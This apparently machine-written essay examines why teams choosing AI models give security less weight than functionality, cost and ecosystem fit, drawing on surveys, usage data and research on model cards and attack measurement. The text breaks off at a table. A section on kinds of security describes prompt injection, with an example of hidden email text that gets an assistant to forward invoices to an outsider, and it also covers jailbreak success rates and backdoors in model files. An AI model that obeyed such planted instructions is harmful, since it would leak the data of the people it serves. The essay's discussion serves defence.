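# Why security counts for less than functionality, cost and ecosystem fit when teams choose AI models

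## How teams choose an AI model, and what security means for a model

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a developer has set by training on large amounts of data. Few software teams train their own model. Most build a product, such as a support chatbot or a tool that reads invoices, around a model that someone else has made. Model selection means choosing which model to use for such a project.

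A team can get a model in two ways. It can send requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and pay for the amount of text processed. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, and run it on hardware it controls. Most downloads come from model hubs, public sites where companies, researchers and hobbyists post models. The biggest is Hugging Face, which held more than 371,000 models in October 2023, according to *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024). *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) puts the number at more than two million. Many teams use both routes. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), presented for the investment firm Amplify Partners, includes a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI. Of those surveyed, 94% used closed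 models and 45% used open-weight ones.

### From shortlist to production

In a small company, the person who picks the model probably also builds with it. Founders and chief technology officers made up 23% of Yaron's respondents and AI engineers another 19%, and about two thirds of the sample worked in organisations of fewer than 100 people. Large companies bring in the chief information officer and the purchasing department. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that companies had come to buy models much as they buy other business software, with checklists and close attention to price. Security was part of those evaluations, and buyers stressed it in interviews.

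*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) describes the steps of choosing a model, based on interviews with 12 engineers. The engineers first specified the task's inputs and outputs and the speed, model size and licence they needed. Then they searched a hub for candidates, and most of them took a high download count as a sign that other people trusted the model. They downloaded a few models, adapted them to their own data, tested them and compared the results. They deployed a model last, and if they had trouble at that stage, they sometimes returned to the search. Ten of the 12 complained of missing information about models, nine complained of models that performed worse than their makers had claimed, and three raised security or privacy risks. Twelve people who publish models on a hub are a narrow sample, and the models of early 2023 were mostly much smaller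 than today's, but the large companies in the 2025 survey followed a similar sequence, using public benchmarks as a first filter and then running their own trials.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so it lets a team rank dozens of models without running any of them. Price comes next. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and prices for similar models can differ a good deal: in mid-2025 Wang and colleagues quoted 26 cents per million tokens for one small Google model and 70 cents for an OpenAI model of comparable ability. Speed matters where a user sits waiting. The licence matters for downloaded models, since some licences restrict commercial use. And then there is the cloud contract. A company that already keeps its databases with Google or Microsoft can add that supplier's models with little new paperwork, and one customer in the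 2025 survey gave this as a reason for choosing Google. The same pull shows in finished AI products. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that 65% of 100 large companies preferred an established supplier's product where one existed, citing trust, integration and simpler purchasing. (The three work for an investor in OpenAI, as they disclose.)

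Yaron asked respondents for their top three considerations when choosing a model for production. Accuracy and quality led with 67%, followed by agentic capabilities (how well the model uses tools and completes multi-step tasks) and cost, both at 53%. Ecosystem and developer experience drew 20%, and latency, the delay before an answer, drew 14%. The published answers have no separate entry for security, and the closest are privacy and data controls, at 33%, and enterprise support and compliance, at 16%.

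Teams choose models often. *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), an earlier edition of the survey, found that more than half of respondents updated their models at least monthly. In practice, teams seem to add models more than they replace them. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand of the company's customers, found that over 70% of organisations used three or more models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of them in its first month, while 22% were still using OpenAI's much older GPT-4o in March 2026. Executives told Wang and colleagues that their teams had tuned long instructions to one provider's model and would have to redo and retest that work to switch to another. A typical project therefore involves many small, quick decisions to add a model and a few decisions to remove one, which take much more work to carry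 out. A six-week security review does not fit the quick decisions well.

*Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering* (Joonbakhsh, Rostami and colleagues, 2025) describes model selection as "largely manual, subjective, and time-consuming". The paper covers research software, where the person choosing often comes from biology or physics and has little training in AI. Its description comes from a summary of earlier literature, not from a survey of teams, and it lists industrial settings among the things still to test. Industry practice appears more orderly at large companies, given the checklists. The description may fit fairly well elsewhere, since 61% of Yaron's respondents evaluated their models' output by manual review or "vibe checks", and 15% by adversarial testing, which means attacking one's own system to see what breaks.

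### Four kinds of security

"Is this model secure?" has no single answer, because a model can fail its users in at least four separate ways.

File security concerns the files a team downloads to use a model. Some file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. Python's pickle format, long common for AI models, is the best-known case. Nguyen and colleagues describe a small model on Hugging Face that classifies text by sentiment and has more than 655,000 downloads. A public database of security scans flags it because loading its pickle file can run arbitrary code. The researchers found 449 software repositories that refer to the model and 24 models that other people had derived from it. The flag is a warning and does not prove an attack. The danger becomes real when a program loads the file with the protective settings off. File security also covers backdoors, which are hidden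 changes that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input.

Resistance to manipulation concerns the running model. The main threat is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is meant to process as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Suppose a company lets an assistant read incoming email and draft replies. Without breaking into any system, an attacker can send an email that contains, in white text on a white background, a request to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. A resistant model summarises the email and ignores the request, while a weak one forwards the invoices. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do, and models are now allowed to do more.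 Among Yaron's respondents who use agents (models that act through tools), the share whose agents can change data rose from 52% in 2025 to 89% in 2026, mostly with a human approving the changes.

Output security is the security of what a model produces, above all code. Suppose a developer asks for a page where customers can look up their orders, and the model writes a program that inserts whatever the customer types directly into a database command. The page works and passes every test the developer thinks to run, so an evaluation of functionality alone would give the model full marks. But a stranger who types a fragment of database language into the search box can read every other customer's orders. This flaw is well known, and a model can introduce it even if nobody has manipulated the model or tampered with its files.

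Provider security is a property of the company that runs the model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, that buyers who reach a model over a provider's interface depend on that provider for security and must send data outside their own network. For this reason, one engineer in the 2023 interviews would not send a sensitive dataset through Hugging Face's hosted service. A private copy of the model inside the buyer's own cloud account removes much of this exposure, but it takes more work to set up and costs more for light use.

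These properties vary independently. An open-weight model in a safe file format, running on a company's own servers, sends nothing to an outside provider but may still follow malicious instructions in an email. With a hosted model, the team does not have to open any model file, and the maker may have trained the model hard against manipulation, but the contract may let the provider keep documents for longer than the team's customers would accept. A model that resists prompt injection well can still write insecure code. Which property matters most depends on the project. Prompt injection poses little risk to a tool that can only sort public news articles, but it may be the largest risk for an assistant with access to a mailbox.

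### What a weight does: a worked example

A weighted sum is a standard method for choosing among products. Each model gets a score on each criterion, each criterion gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the team chooses the model with the highest weighted total. Security "counts for less" than functionality when its weight is smaller. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a research tool that ranks models from Hugging Face. Most teams never write down such a sum, but their choices can be read as if they had.

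Here are two invented models, scored from 0 to 10, where a higher score for cost means a cheaper model:

| Criterion | Weight | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 0.50 | 9 | 8 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 6 | 7 |
| Ecosystem fit | 0.25 | 9 | 7 |
| Security | 0 | 3 | 8 |

P wins by 8.25 to 7.5. Its security score of 3 has no effect, and would have none if it were 0.

If security is given a weight *w* and the other three weights shrink in proportion so that the total stays at 1, P's score becomes 8.25(1 − *w*) + 3*w* and Q's becomes 7.5(1 − *w*) + 8*w*. Q overtakes P when 5*w* exceeds 0.75(1 − *w*), which means a *w* above about 0.13. P still wins by 7.73 to 7.55 at a weight of 0.10, but Q wins by 7.58 to 7.46 at 0.15. Security can therefore change the outcome with only about a quarter of functionality's original weight.

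That low threshold depends on the gap between the models, though. It equals P's lead on the other criteria divided by the sum of that lead and Q's lead on security, which here is 0.75 / (0.75 + 5). If P scored 7 for security instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43, and a team would switch to Q only if it gave security nearly as much weight as all the other criteria combined. When rival models are about equally secure, even a heavy weight on security changes few decisions.

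A weighted sum also lets strengths offset weaknesses, so enough functionality can make up for any security failing. A knockout criterion prevents this by setting a minimum that a model must meet to be considered at all. With a minimum of 5 for security, P drops out before anyone adds up its scores, and Q wins even if security has a weight of zero. HugSelect, by Joonbakhsh and colleagues, applies this idea by treating a user's must-haves as hard constraints. Its running example, an assistant that answers clinical questions, specifies the task, licence, file format, efficiency and reliability, but has no security criterion.

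Surveys are hard to interpret when teams use some criteria only to rule models out. Only a fifth of Yaron's respondents put reliability among their top three considerations. Yaron suggests that reliability may have become a threshold, which people stop listing once every serious candidate is reliable enough. Security could work the same way. A team that rejects insecure models at the outset and a team that never thinks about security might both answer "quality, cost, tool use". To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask whether the team had a minimum standard for security, how it tested for it, and which model had last failed.

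What developers write about models is also only a rough guide to how teams choose them. Joonbakhsh and colleagues used a language model to sort 30,214 review snippets by topic, and its labels were right for 84% of a checked sample. It found that 29% of the snippets concerned whether a model did its job and 1.6% concerned security. However, people post about what they notice, and a wrong answer is far easier to notice than a weakness nobody has yet exploited.

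The single security score in the example is also a problem because it averages different kinds of security. A model that scores 9 for file security, output security and provider security but 1 for resistance to manipulation averages 7, above a minimum of 5. That average is no use if the model will read strangers' email, which may contain text written to manipulate it. A sensible minimum would apply separately to each kind of security the project depends on.

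### Two meanings of "under-weighted"

A team may be right to give security little weight, for example in a tool that handles only public data. "Under-weighted" means that security's weight is too low by some standard, and people who use the word have two different standards in mind.

One is the team's own interest. Suppose choosing P over Q raises the yearly chance of a serious breach from 1% to 3%, and P's other advantages are worth $20,000 a year to the team. If a breach would cost the team $1.5 million, its expected loss rises by 2% of that, or $30,000 a year. A team that picks P has then misjudged the risk or never considered it, and has made a choice that is worse by its own standards.

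The other standard is what is best for everyone affected. If the probabilities stay the same but a breach costs the team $200,000 and its customers $2 million, choosing P adds only $4,000 to the team's expected loss, so P is the right choice for the team. But it adds $44,000 to the combined expected loss of the team and its customers, so Q is the better choice overall, assuming that P's advantages benefit only the team.

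Better information about P's security could correct the choice in the $1.5 million case. In the other case, the team has already calculated correctly, so it would keep choosing P until a contract, a law or an insurer made it bear more of the customers' loss.

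## The view that security already counts, and what usage data say about it

Some survey evidence casts doubt on the assumption that teams give security little weight. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* drew more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. Developers ranked their reasons for rejecting a technology, and security or privacy concerns came first overall, ahead of prohibitive pricing and the availability of a better alternative. Poor usability came fourth. If developers choose AI models the same way, security counts for more than cost, and the ranking in Yaron's survey is misleading.

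People who hold this view can explain why the two surveys differ by treating security as a minimum standard that a model must meet to be considered. Yaron asked what respondents consider when they choose a model, while Stack Overflow asked what makes them reject a technology, and respondents are more likely to mention a minimum standard when asked the second question. But the argument works only if somebody has checked that the candidates meet the standard, and it is far from certain that anyone does this for AI models.

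The Stack Overflow result is also weaker evidence than its first place suggests. The median respondent ranked security or privacy third and price fourth, so the lead is small. The question covered technology in general, with no separate entry for AI models. Security and privacy were a single option, so the result doesn't distinguish developers who fear hostile code from those who dislike a vendor's data collection.

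A smaller survey points the same way. Ansari and Barcomb (2025), in *A Survey for What Developers Require in AI-powered Tools*, studied how people choose software components, the ready-made blocks that developers build into their programs. They collected 99 responses in the last weeks of 2024. Each person picked the five most important criteria for judging a component and then ranked them. With five points for a first place, four for a second and so on down to one, the published rankings give these totals for eight of the leading criteria:

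| Criterion | People who picked it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Active development or community | 30 | 87 |
| Reliability | 33 | 87 |
| Security | 27 | 87 |
| Cost | 27 | 77 |
| Architecture | 22 | 68 |
| Documentation quality | 29 | 67 |
| Functionality | 17 | 64 |
| Ease of use | 27 | 61 |

Security ties for the most-chosen criterion, ten points ahead of cost. Respondents spread their votes over many criteria, so only 28% chose it. Fewer people ranked functionality, but eight of those 15 put it first, compared with six of the 25 who ranked security. Many of the others may have left functionality out because they would never consider a component that cannot do the job. Its low rank therefore does not prove that security matters more to respondents.

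Ansari and Barcomb also asked about common mistakes in choosing components. Of 78 people, 23 named overlooking security vulnerabilities, more than the 15 who named choosing on cost alone. Asked why people pick the wrong component, 45 of 71 cited time pressure and 40 cited lack of information. People can sincerely regard security as critical and still skip the check when a deadline is close. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and LinkedIn invitations, and 23 of the 99 respondents were academic researchers. Security is also easier to rank for components than for models, because a developer can run a scanner such as Snyk, which some respondents mentioned, over a component and get a list of known flaws.

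### Firms that rule models out

A company's refusal to use a whole class of models is better evidence of a knockout criterion than any ranking. In *Security in a Workflow*, Basu and Staron (2026) built a system in which AI agents find and repair vulnerabilities in C programs. They favoured open-weight models, partly because security practitioners in industry had told them of reservations about sending sensitive source code to proprietary hosted models. One respondent to the component survey wrote that their company "does not want AI to get sensitive data." The engineer in the 2023 interviews who would not put a sensitive dataset through Hugging Face's hosted service had made a similar choice.

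Basu and Staron then tested 25 open-weight models on their knowledge of cybersecurity. They kept the eight best, which all scored between 95% and 99%, and from those chose three that could work with external tools. They rejected two models that had tied for the highest score because those models couldn't do so. The test measured functionality, since the project needed models that knew about security. They describe no comparison of how well the candidates resist manipulation. Provider security had helped to limit the options, and they chose among the remaining models on functionality. This was a research project, and its account of industry rests on conversations. But a company that chose this way could truthfully say that security comes first, while having a strict minimum for one kind of security and none for the other three.

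Complete bans on AI tools appear to be rare. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed its readers, and 130 of about 3,000 respondents said they used no AI tools. Some worked for employers that forbid them, while others found the tools unhelpful or objected on ethical grounds. Even if all 130 worked under a ban, they would be about 4% of the sample. Another 312 respondents did not mention AI tools. This count would also miss rules that allow only one approved provider, which are probably more common than complete bans.

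### What people say and what they use

Economists separate stated preference, what people say matters to them, from revealed preference, what their choices show. The two often diverge for AI tools. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals and read 190 Reddit posts and comments, when coding assistants were still fairly new. People had many worries about security and quality but still used the assistants widely for security-critical work, including writing code, finding vulnerabilities and threat modelling (working out how an attacker might get into a system). Because they distrusted the suggestions, they checked them much as they would check code written by a person.

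The same split between attitude and use appears on a larger scale. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Yet in the 2025 survey, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of these tools and only 33% trusted it. Developers can sincerely worry about a tool, and work more carefully because of that worry, but still choose the same tool.

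Records of use and payment therefore offer a check on the surveys. Much of the public research draws on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and two for the investment firm a16z. They used records of each request's model, time, token count and cost, plus subject labels that an automatic classifier had given to about 0.25% of the traffic. They had no access to the text of the requests.

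By late 2025 open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter. More than half of those tokens went to roleplay (interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters), for which users may value looser content filters. Programming made up another 15–20%. Their uses other than roleplay accounted for only about a sixth of all OpenRouter traffic, so the one-third share overstates how often software teams pick open-weight models for ordinary business tasks.

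Aubakirova and colleagues also compared each model's total use with the average price customers paid, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 15 cents, yet the Claude model was used about 50% more. Many very cheap models were also little used. The researchers conclude that customers pay extra for quality, reliability and trust. That is plausible, but usage records don't show why customers chose a model, and "trust" could mean confidence in a model's answers as easily as confidence in its security.

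### The price of a comparable model

A cheap model may be a worse one, so a fair comparison has to hold ability constant. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to do this using data from OpenRouter's web pages and records of company use from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. (Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft, and one works for both Amazon and a university.) They measured ability with an index of eight benchmarks, none of which tests security. The benchmarks cover knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and work with long documents.

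The paper related the logarithm of the price of 152 models to their index score, whether they were open-weight or closed, and other features such as how much text they can take in. Being open-weight lowered the logarithm of the price by about 2, so an open-weight model cost about 87% less than a closed model with the same score (*e*⁻² ≈ 0.135). Different versions of the calculation give savings between 85% and 91%, which the paper rounds to 90%.

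Despite that discount, open-weight models remained a minority choice. Their share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share was consistently below 30%, which does not fit the August peak. They link the rise to more capable open-weight releases and the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model.

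Demirer and colleagues then estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use changes when a price changes by 1%. Comparing different models understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. This probably explains much of the flat trend that Aubakirova and colleagues found. To address this, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. They related the logarithm of each host's daily tokens to the logarithm of its price, allowing for speed, delay and maximum input length. The elasticity was −0.55 across all models and −1.08 among hosts of the same model. It was −1.11 in the strictest version, which also removes lasting differences between hosts. A host that cuts its price by 10% can expect about 11% more use in the short run.

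This response to price doesn't show that buyers care little about security. The hosts run the same parameters, so resistance to manipulation and output security should be nearly identical across hosts. Provider security can differ, since hosts vary in nationality and in what they do with customers' data. But no version of the calculation has a variable for provider security, although OpenRouter's pages list hosts' data-retention policies, and the strictest version removes any such difference that stays constant over time. Some of the response to price is also automatic, because customers can let OpenRouter's software choose the host, and the software takes price into account.

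The Azure records follow individual companies from July 2023 to June 2025. Over that period, the share using only one model in a given month fell from more than three quarters to slightly more than half. Most companies that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues read as a sign of experimentation. Datadog's later finding that over 70% of organisations used three or more models is compatible with this if the additional models do little of the work. In that case, a company's security risk depends mainly on which model it uses most, though a minor model with access to a mailbox could still do a lot of damage.

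### What the unclaimed savings could mean

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much money buyers could save by switching from closed to open-weight models. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use on OpenRouter and looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Where one existed, they calculated what buyers would have spent if all the closed model's traffic had gone to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and it also led on a coding benchmark. Qwen cost 18 cents per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, yet GPT-4.1 had orders of magnitude more use.

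The simulated switch cut OpenRouter customers' total bill by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and the rule for picking a substitute. The median cut of 71% would save $24.8 billion a year across an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, but this is a rough extrapolation because OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less. In a separate regression, open-weight models were used 63–88% less than closed models with the same price and benchmark scores. The gap stayed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in versions that allowed benchmark scores to affect use differently for open-weight and closed models.

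Those who think security already counts can read the $24.8 billion as what buyers pay for trust. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 in about a year, and a team that handles customer records has good reason to hesitate before sending them to an unfamiliar host. With GPT-4.1, the same team would deal with OpenAI or Microsoft, which may already have a contract with its employer. Many of the cheaper and better-scoring models in the simulation are also Chinese, and some companies will not use Chinese models at any price. Nagle and Yue list brand or trust, aversion to foreign models, and switching costs as possible causes, and say that they cannot separate them. Demirer and colleagues also mention privacy concerns, weaker brands and less customer support.

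Other facts fit this reading less well. Chinese open-weight models went from as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, so aversion to them cannot have stopped the platform's customers as a whole, though it may have stopped some. Nagle and Yue also point out that customers could get part of the savings by switching to other closed models, and distrust of open-weight models cannot explain why people pass up a cheaper closed one.

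Differences in quality that benchmarks miss could explain much of this. Anthropic's models received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, at prices well above those of capable rivals. Many customers also stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after its successor was released with better scores, which Demirer and colleagues take as evidence that models differ in ways public benchmarks do not capture. For example, a model that scores two points lower may be the better buy if it reliably follows a company's formatting rules, an advantage no index would measure.

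Habit and the difficulty of switching also matter. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one as use of the new model rose, while use of other makers' models barely changed. Customers evidently found changing models easier, or more attractive, than changing makers. This fits what executives told Wang and colleagues about instructions tuned to one provider's models. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that about 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. They suggest that these early customers had found a model that solved their problem and then built their systems around it.

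Shares on OpenRouter shift within weeks of a release, which gives some reason to think that quality and price, rather than security, are the main cause of these movements. The ten models that led in December 2025, with about 60% of all use, did not exist in February. A new release changes what customers can do and what they pay, but evidence about its security usually takes longer to build up. Customers who adopt it at once have either trusted the maker's own testing or not considered security. Trusting the maker is different from comparing models on security, though it may be sensible and would help explain why people so readily replace one Claude model with another.

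OpenRouter, however, is a poor place to look for buyers with strict security requirements, because its customers have already agreed to send their text through an intermediary to whichever company hosts the model. A bank that runs open-weight models on its own servers does not appear in the data, nor does a hospital that will buy only directly from its cloud supplier. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that enterprise use and locally hosted models are largely missing from their data. The Azure records probably include more established companies, but in that period they mostly involved OpenAI's models, so they are little help in studying how buyers choose between makers. If security is a knockout criterion for any buyers, they are probably buyers these datasets miss.

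A more basic problem is that neither the OpenRouter data nor the Azure data measure security. Even if the popular closed models resist prompt injection better than the cheap open-weight ones, the records would look the same whether buyers chose the closed models for that reason or because they write better code. If the popular models are no more secure, buyers might still have chosen them in the mistaken belief that they were. To estimate how much security matters to buyers, a researcher would need security scores that buyers could see when they chose, and would have to separate the effect of those scores from that of quality and brand. The surveys do not provide this estimate either, because none of them asked people to trade a model's security against its functionality or price.

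Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter gives customers a 1% discount for letting it use their calls in its public rankings. The share of customers who accept would give a rough, narrow measure of how many people will give up a little privacy for a very small saving.

### Agents: more use, less worry

Agents are a harder test of the claim that security already counts, because a manipulated agent can delete files or send messages as well as give a bad answer. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports a late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Since the 2025 survey, the share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59%, and the share using them daily from 14% to 37%. The share who strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents had fallen from 56% to 44%.

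Worries about accuracy and cost faded along with worries about security, so the decline in security worries may not simply mean that agents improved and people wanted them enough to overlook an unresolved problem. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who saw cost as a barrier fell from 53% to 38%. Accuracy and security remained the two biggest concerns, so security seems to have kept its place relative to the other objections as all of them weakened.

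People may also worry less because they have limited what agents can do. In the 2026 survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own. A developer who approves every change has less to fear from a manipulated agent and can reasonably call security a smaller barrier. In that case, security has affected how people use agents, but it may or may not have affected which model they picked.

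The drop from 56% to 44% calls for some caution because the 2026 sample was much smaller than the 2025 one, and there is no sign that the same people answered both times. The 44% is also hard to reconcile with Stack Overflow's accompanying breakdown by job, in which 12% of full-stack developers, 24% of senior executives and about 30% of software architects and engineering managers "definitely" agreed that they had security or privacy concerns. No listed group comes near 44%. The headline figure may include people who agreed only somewhat, in which case part of the fall since 2025 could come from a change in how answers were counted.

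The breakdown also bears on the knockout idea. If companies were rejecting agents on security grounds, many employees should have run into the rules. Yet 63% of full-stack developers, 60% of architects, 57% of engineering managers and half of senior executives disagreed that policy from their IT or information security department was a barrier to using agents. This could mean that few companies have demanding rules. It could also mean that the security department had approved a tool before anyone asked for it, so developers never saw the refusals, which would make the screening hard to detect by asking them.

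Somebody has to attack a model, though, to find out whether it meets a minimum for resistance to manipulation. Only 15% of Yaron's respondents evaluated their models that way. If the other 85% do have a minimum, they are relying on someone else to test whether their models meet it, most likely the company that made the model.

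## The view that teams lack the knowledge and the measures to compare security

A team that leaves security testing to model makers can compare the security of their models only if the makers publish comparable results. Some people think security counts for less because teams lack such results. Buyers can easily compare numbers for capability and price, but security mostly has no such numbers, and few of the people who choose models have learned to ask for them. On this view, teams care about security and would give it more weight if they could compare it.

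The worked example gave models P and Q security scores of 3 and 8. A real team has to find those scores itself, and leaving the row blank has the same effect as giving security a weight of zero.

### What makers publish

The main source of information about a model on a model hub is its model card, a page where the publisher describes it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and finds cards for 498 of them. About 75% included fields on safety, often inside a general description file. The researchers searched for safety-related keywords, so a card could probably qualify if it warned about biased answers but omitted the model's resistance to attack. The share with usable security information is presumably much lower. Safety information is even rarer in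 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what an AI system contains. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports a safety risk assessment for fewer than 10% of about 98,000 Hugging Face models.

Capability scores are often missing too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face model cards, but *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found no information about evaluation in about 74% of the cards inspected by hand. The two papers looked at different models, which may explain much of the gap. If the 74% figure is closer to the truth for ordinary hub models, many teams choose without a published capability score. They manage because they can produce their own, as the 12 engineers in the 2023 interviews did by running a few candidates on their own data.

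A security score is harder to produce than a functionality score. To test whether a model can read invoices, a team needs a few hundred invoices and the right answers, which it probably has. To test whether the model ignores instructions hidden in an invoice, somebody has to write those instructions and keep rewriting them when they fail, as a real attacker would. A clean result also proves less. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate all 100 would fail about one time in 20. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails and needs only one to work.

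The capability scores that buyers use are also flawed. The paper *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) uses medicine as its example and warns against choosing models by leaderboards (public rankings by score) alone. Large companies still use public benchmarks as a first filter. Buyers would probably make some use of a crude security ranking too, if they saw it alongside the other scores.

### Attack figures that do not line up

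Some makers publish the results of attacks on their own models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make a model do what the attacker wants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both this rate and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. In several areas, including prompt injection, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios a persistent automated search could find an attack that worked. Both rates come after more than sixty other figures, so a buyer would have to look hard for them.

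A model's attack success rate depends on how many attempts the test allows. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 300 tries has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. Two makers with equally resistant models could therefore accurately report 1% and 95%, if one measured single attempts and the other measured sets of 300.

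*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Microsoft) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates have to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. People often compare rates that don't meet this condition, for instance when one tester counts the best of many tries and another counts single tries. This is like ranking two medical treatments by comparing three-year survival under one with two-year survival under the other. The kinds of harm the attacker seeks and the attacker's resources also have to match.

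Their other condition is measurement validity, which means the test must measure what it claims to measure. Validity depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. If a tester counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the word "hibiscus", the resulting rate would be exact but would not show how often attacks worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons that fail one of these conditions.

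The choice of judging procedure can greatly change the measured success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three models and judged success by three procedures. The average success rate was 68.3% under one procedure, 26.8% under another and 20.0% under the third. One kind of jailbreak worked 52.7% of the time under one procedure and 6.7% under another.

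The order of the models matters more to a buyer than their exact scores, though, and the order held up better here. Vicuna, an older open-weight model, had the highest overall rate under all three procedures, and the reversals the researchers could establish were between kinds of attack. Three models are too few to settle much, but the result gives some hope that a single tester who attacks every candidate the same way can rank them usefully, even if the percentages mean little. A buyer who compares the makers' own figures can't count on getting a useful ranking.

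### What the people who choose have learned

Better measures of security would help only people who know to look for them. The most detailed study of what practitioners know is now dated. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. They worked on predictive models that forecast sales, classified images or recommended products. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks that work through a model's inputs or its training data, and only one reported having tested a model for weakness to them.

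Mink and colleagues name three barriers to defending these systems:

- Employers gave people little reason to learn about the attacks, and what material existed was mostly either difficult research papers or superficial podcasts and blogs.
- People could not assess how exposed their own models were.
- Company structures and goals worked against defences. Often nobody had the job of protecting models, and defences competed with deadlines, budgets and accuracy.

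Some participants who had heard of the attacks misjudged them. One participant's company let outsiders query its models through an interface, so anyone who could send a query could try to feed a model deceptive inputs. The participant believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.

These findings are a poor guide to how much teams know today. The participants were mostly thinking about models they or their colleagues had trained, while most teams now choose among models trained by others. The interviews also took place before companies commonly let language models read mailboxes and change databases. An engineer who had never heard of attacks on a sales forecast may well have heard of prompt injection since.

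In a more recent but narrower study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report that 68% of their 12 industry participants expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy. That figure presumably represents eight people. The other four expected the practices to take time or reduce overall performance. The researchers recruited some participants from their university's alumni and others at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may be much older than the paper.

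The belief could still matter, because people who assume that a more secure model must be less accurate may not look for one that is both secure and accurate. The assumption had some basis for the predictive models of 2023, since adding certain defences to a model does lower its accuracy. But it does not hold when a team chooses between two finished models, because one can be both more accurate and harder to manipulate.

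Kakkad and colleagues also found that people with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with concern. This would support the view, because many people who choose models come from machine learning. But the evidence is thin. The researchers ran six such tests on 12 people. For work experience, the *p*-value (the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance) was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. These values are close, even though they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

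Developers' own discussions show what they notice in practice. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They read a sample of 753 and sorted the problems and the proposed solutions by where they lay:

| Area | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
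| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
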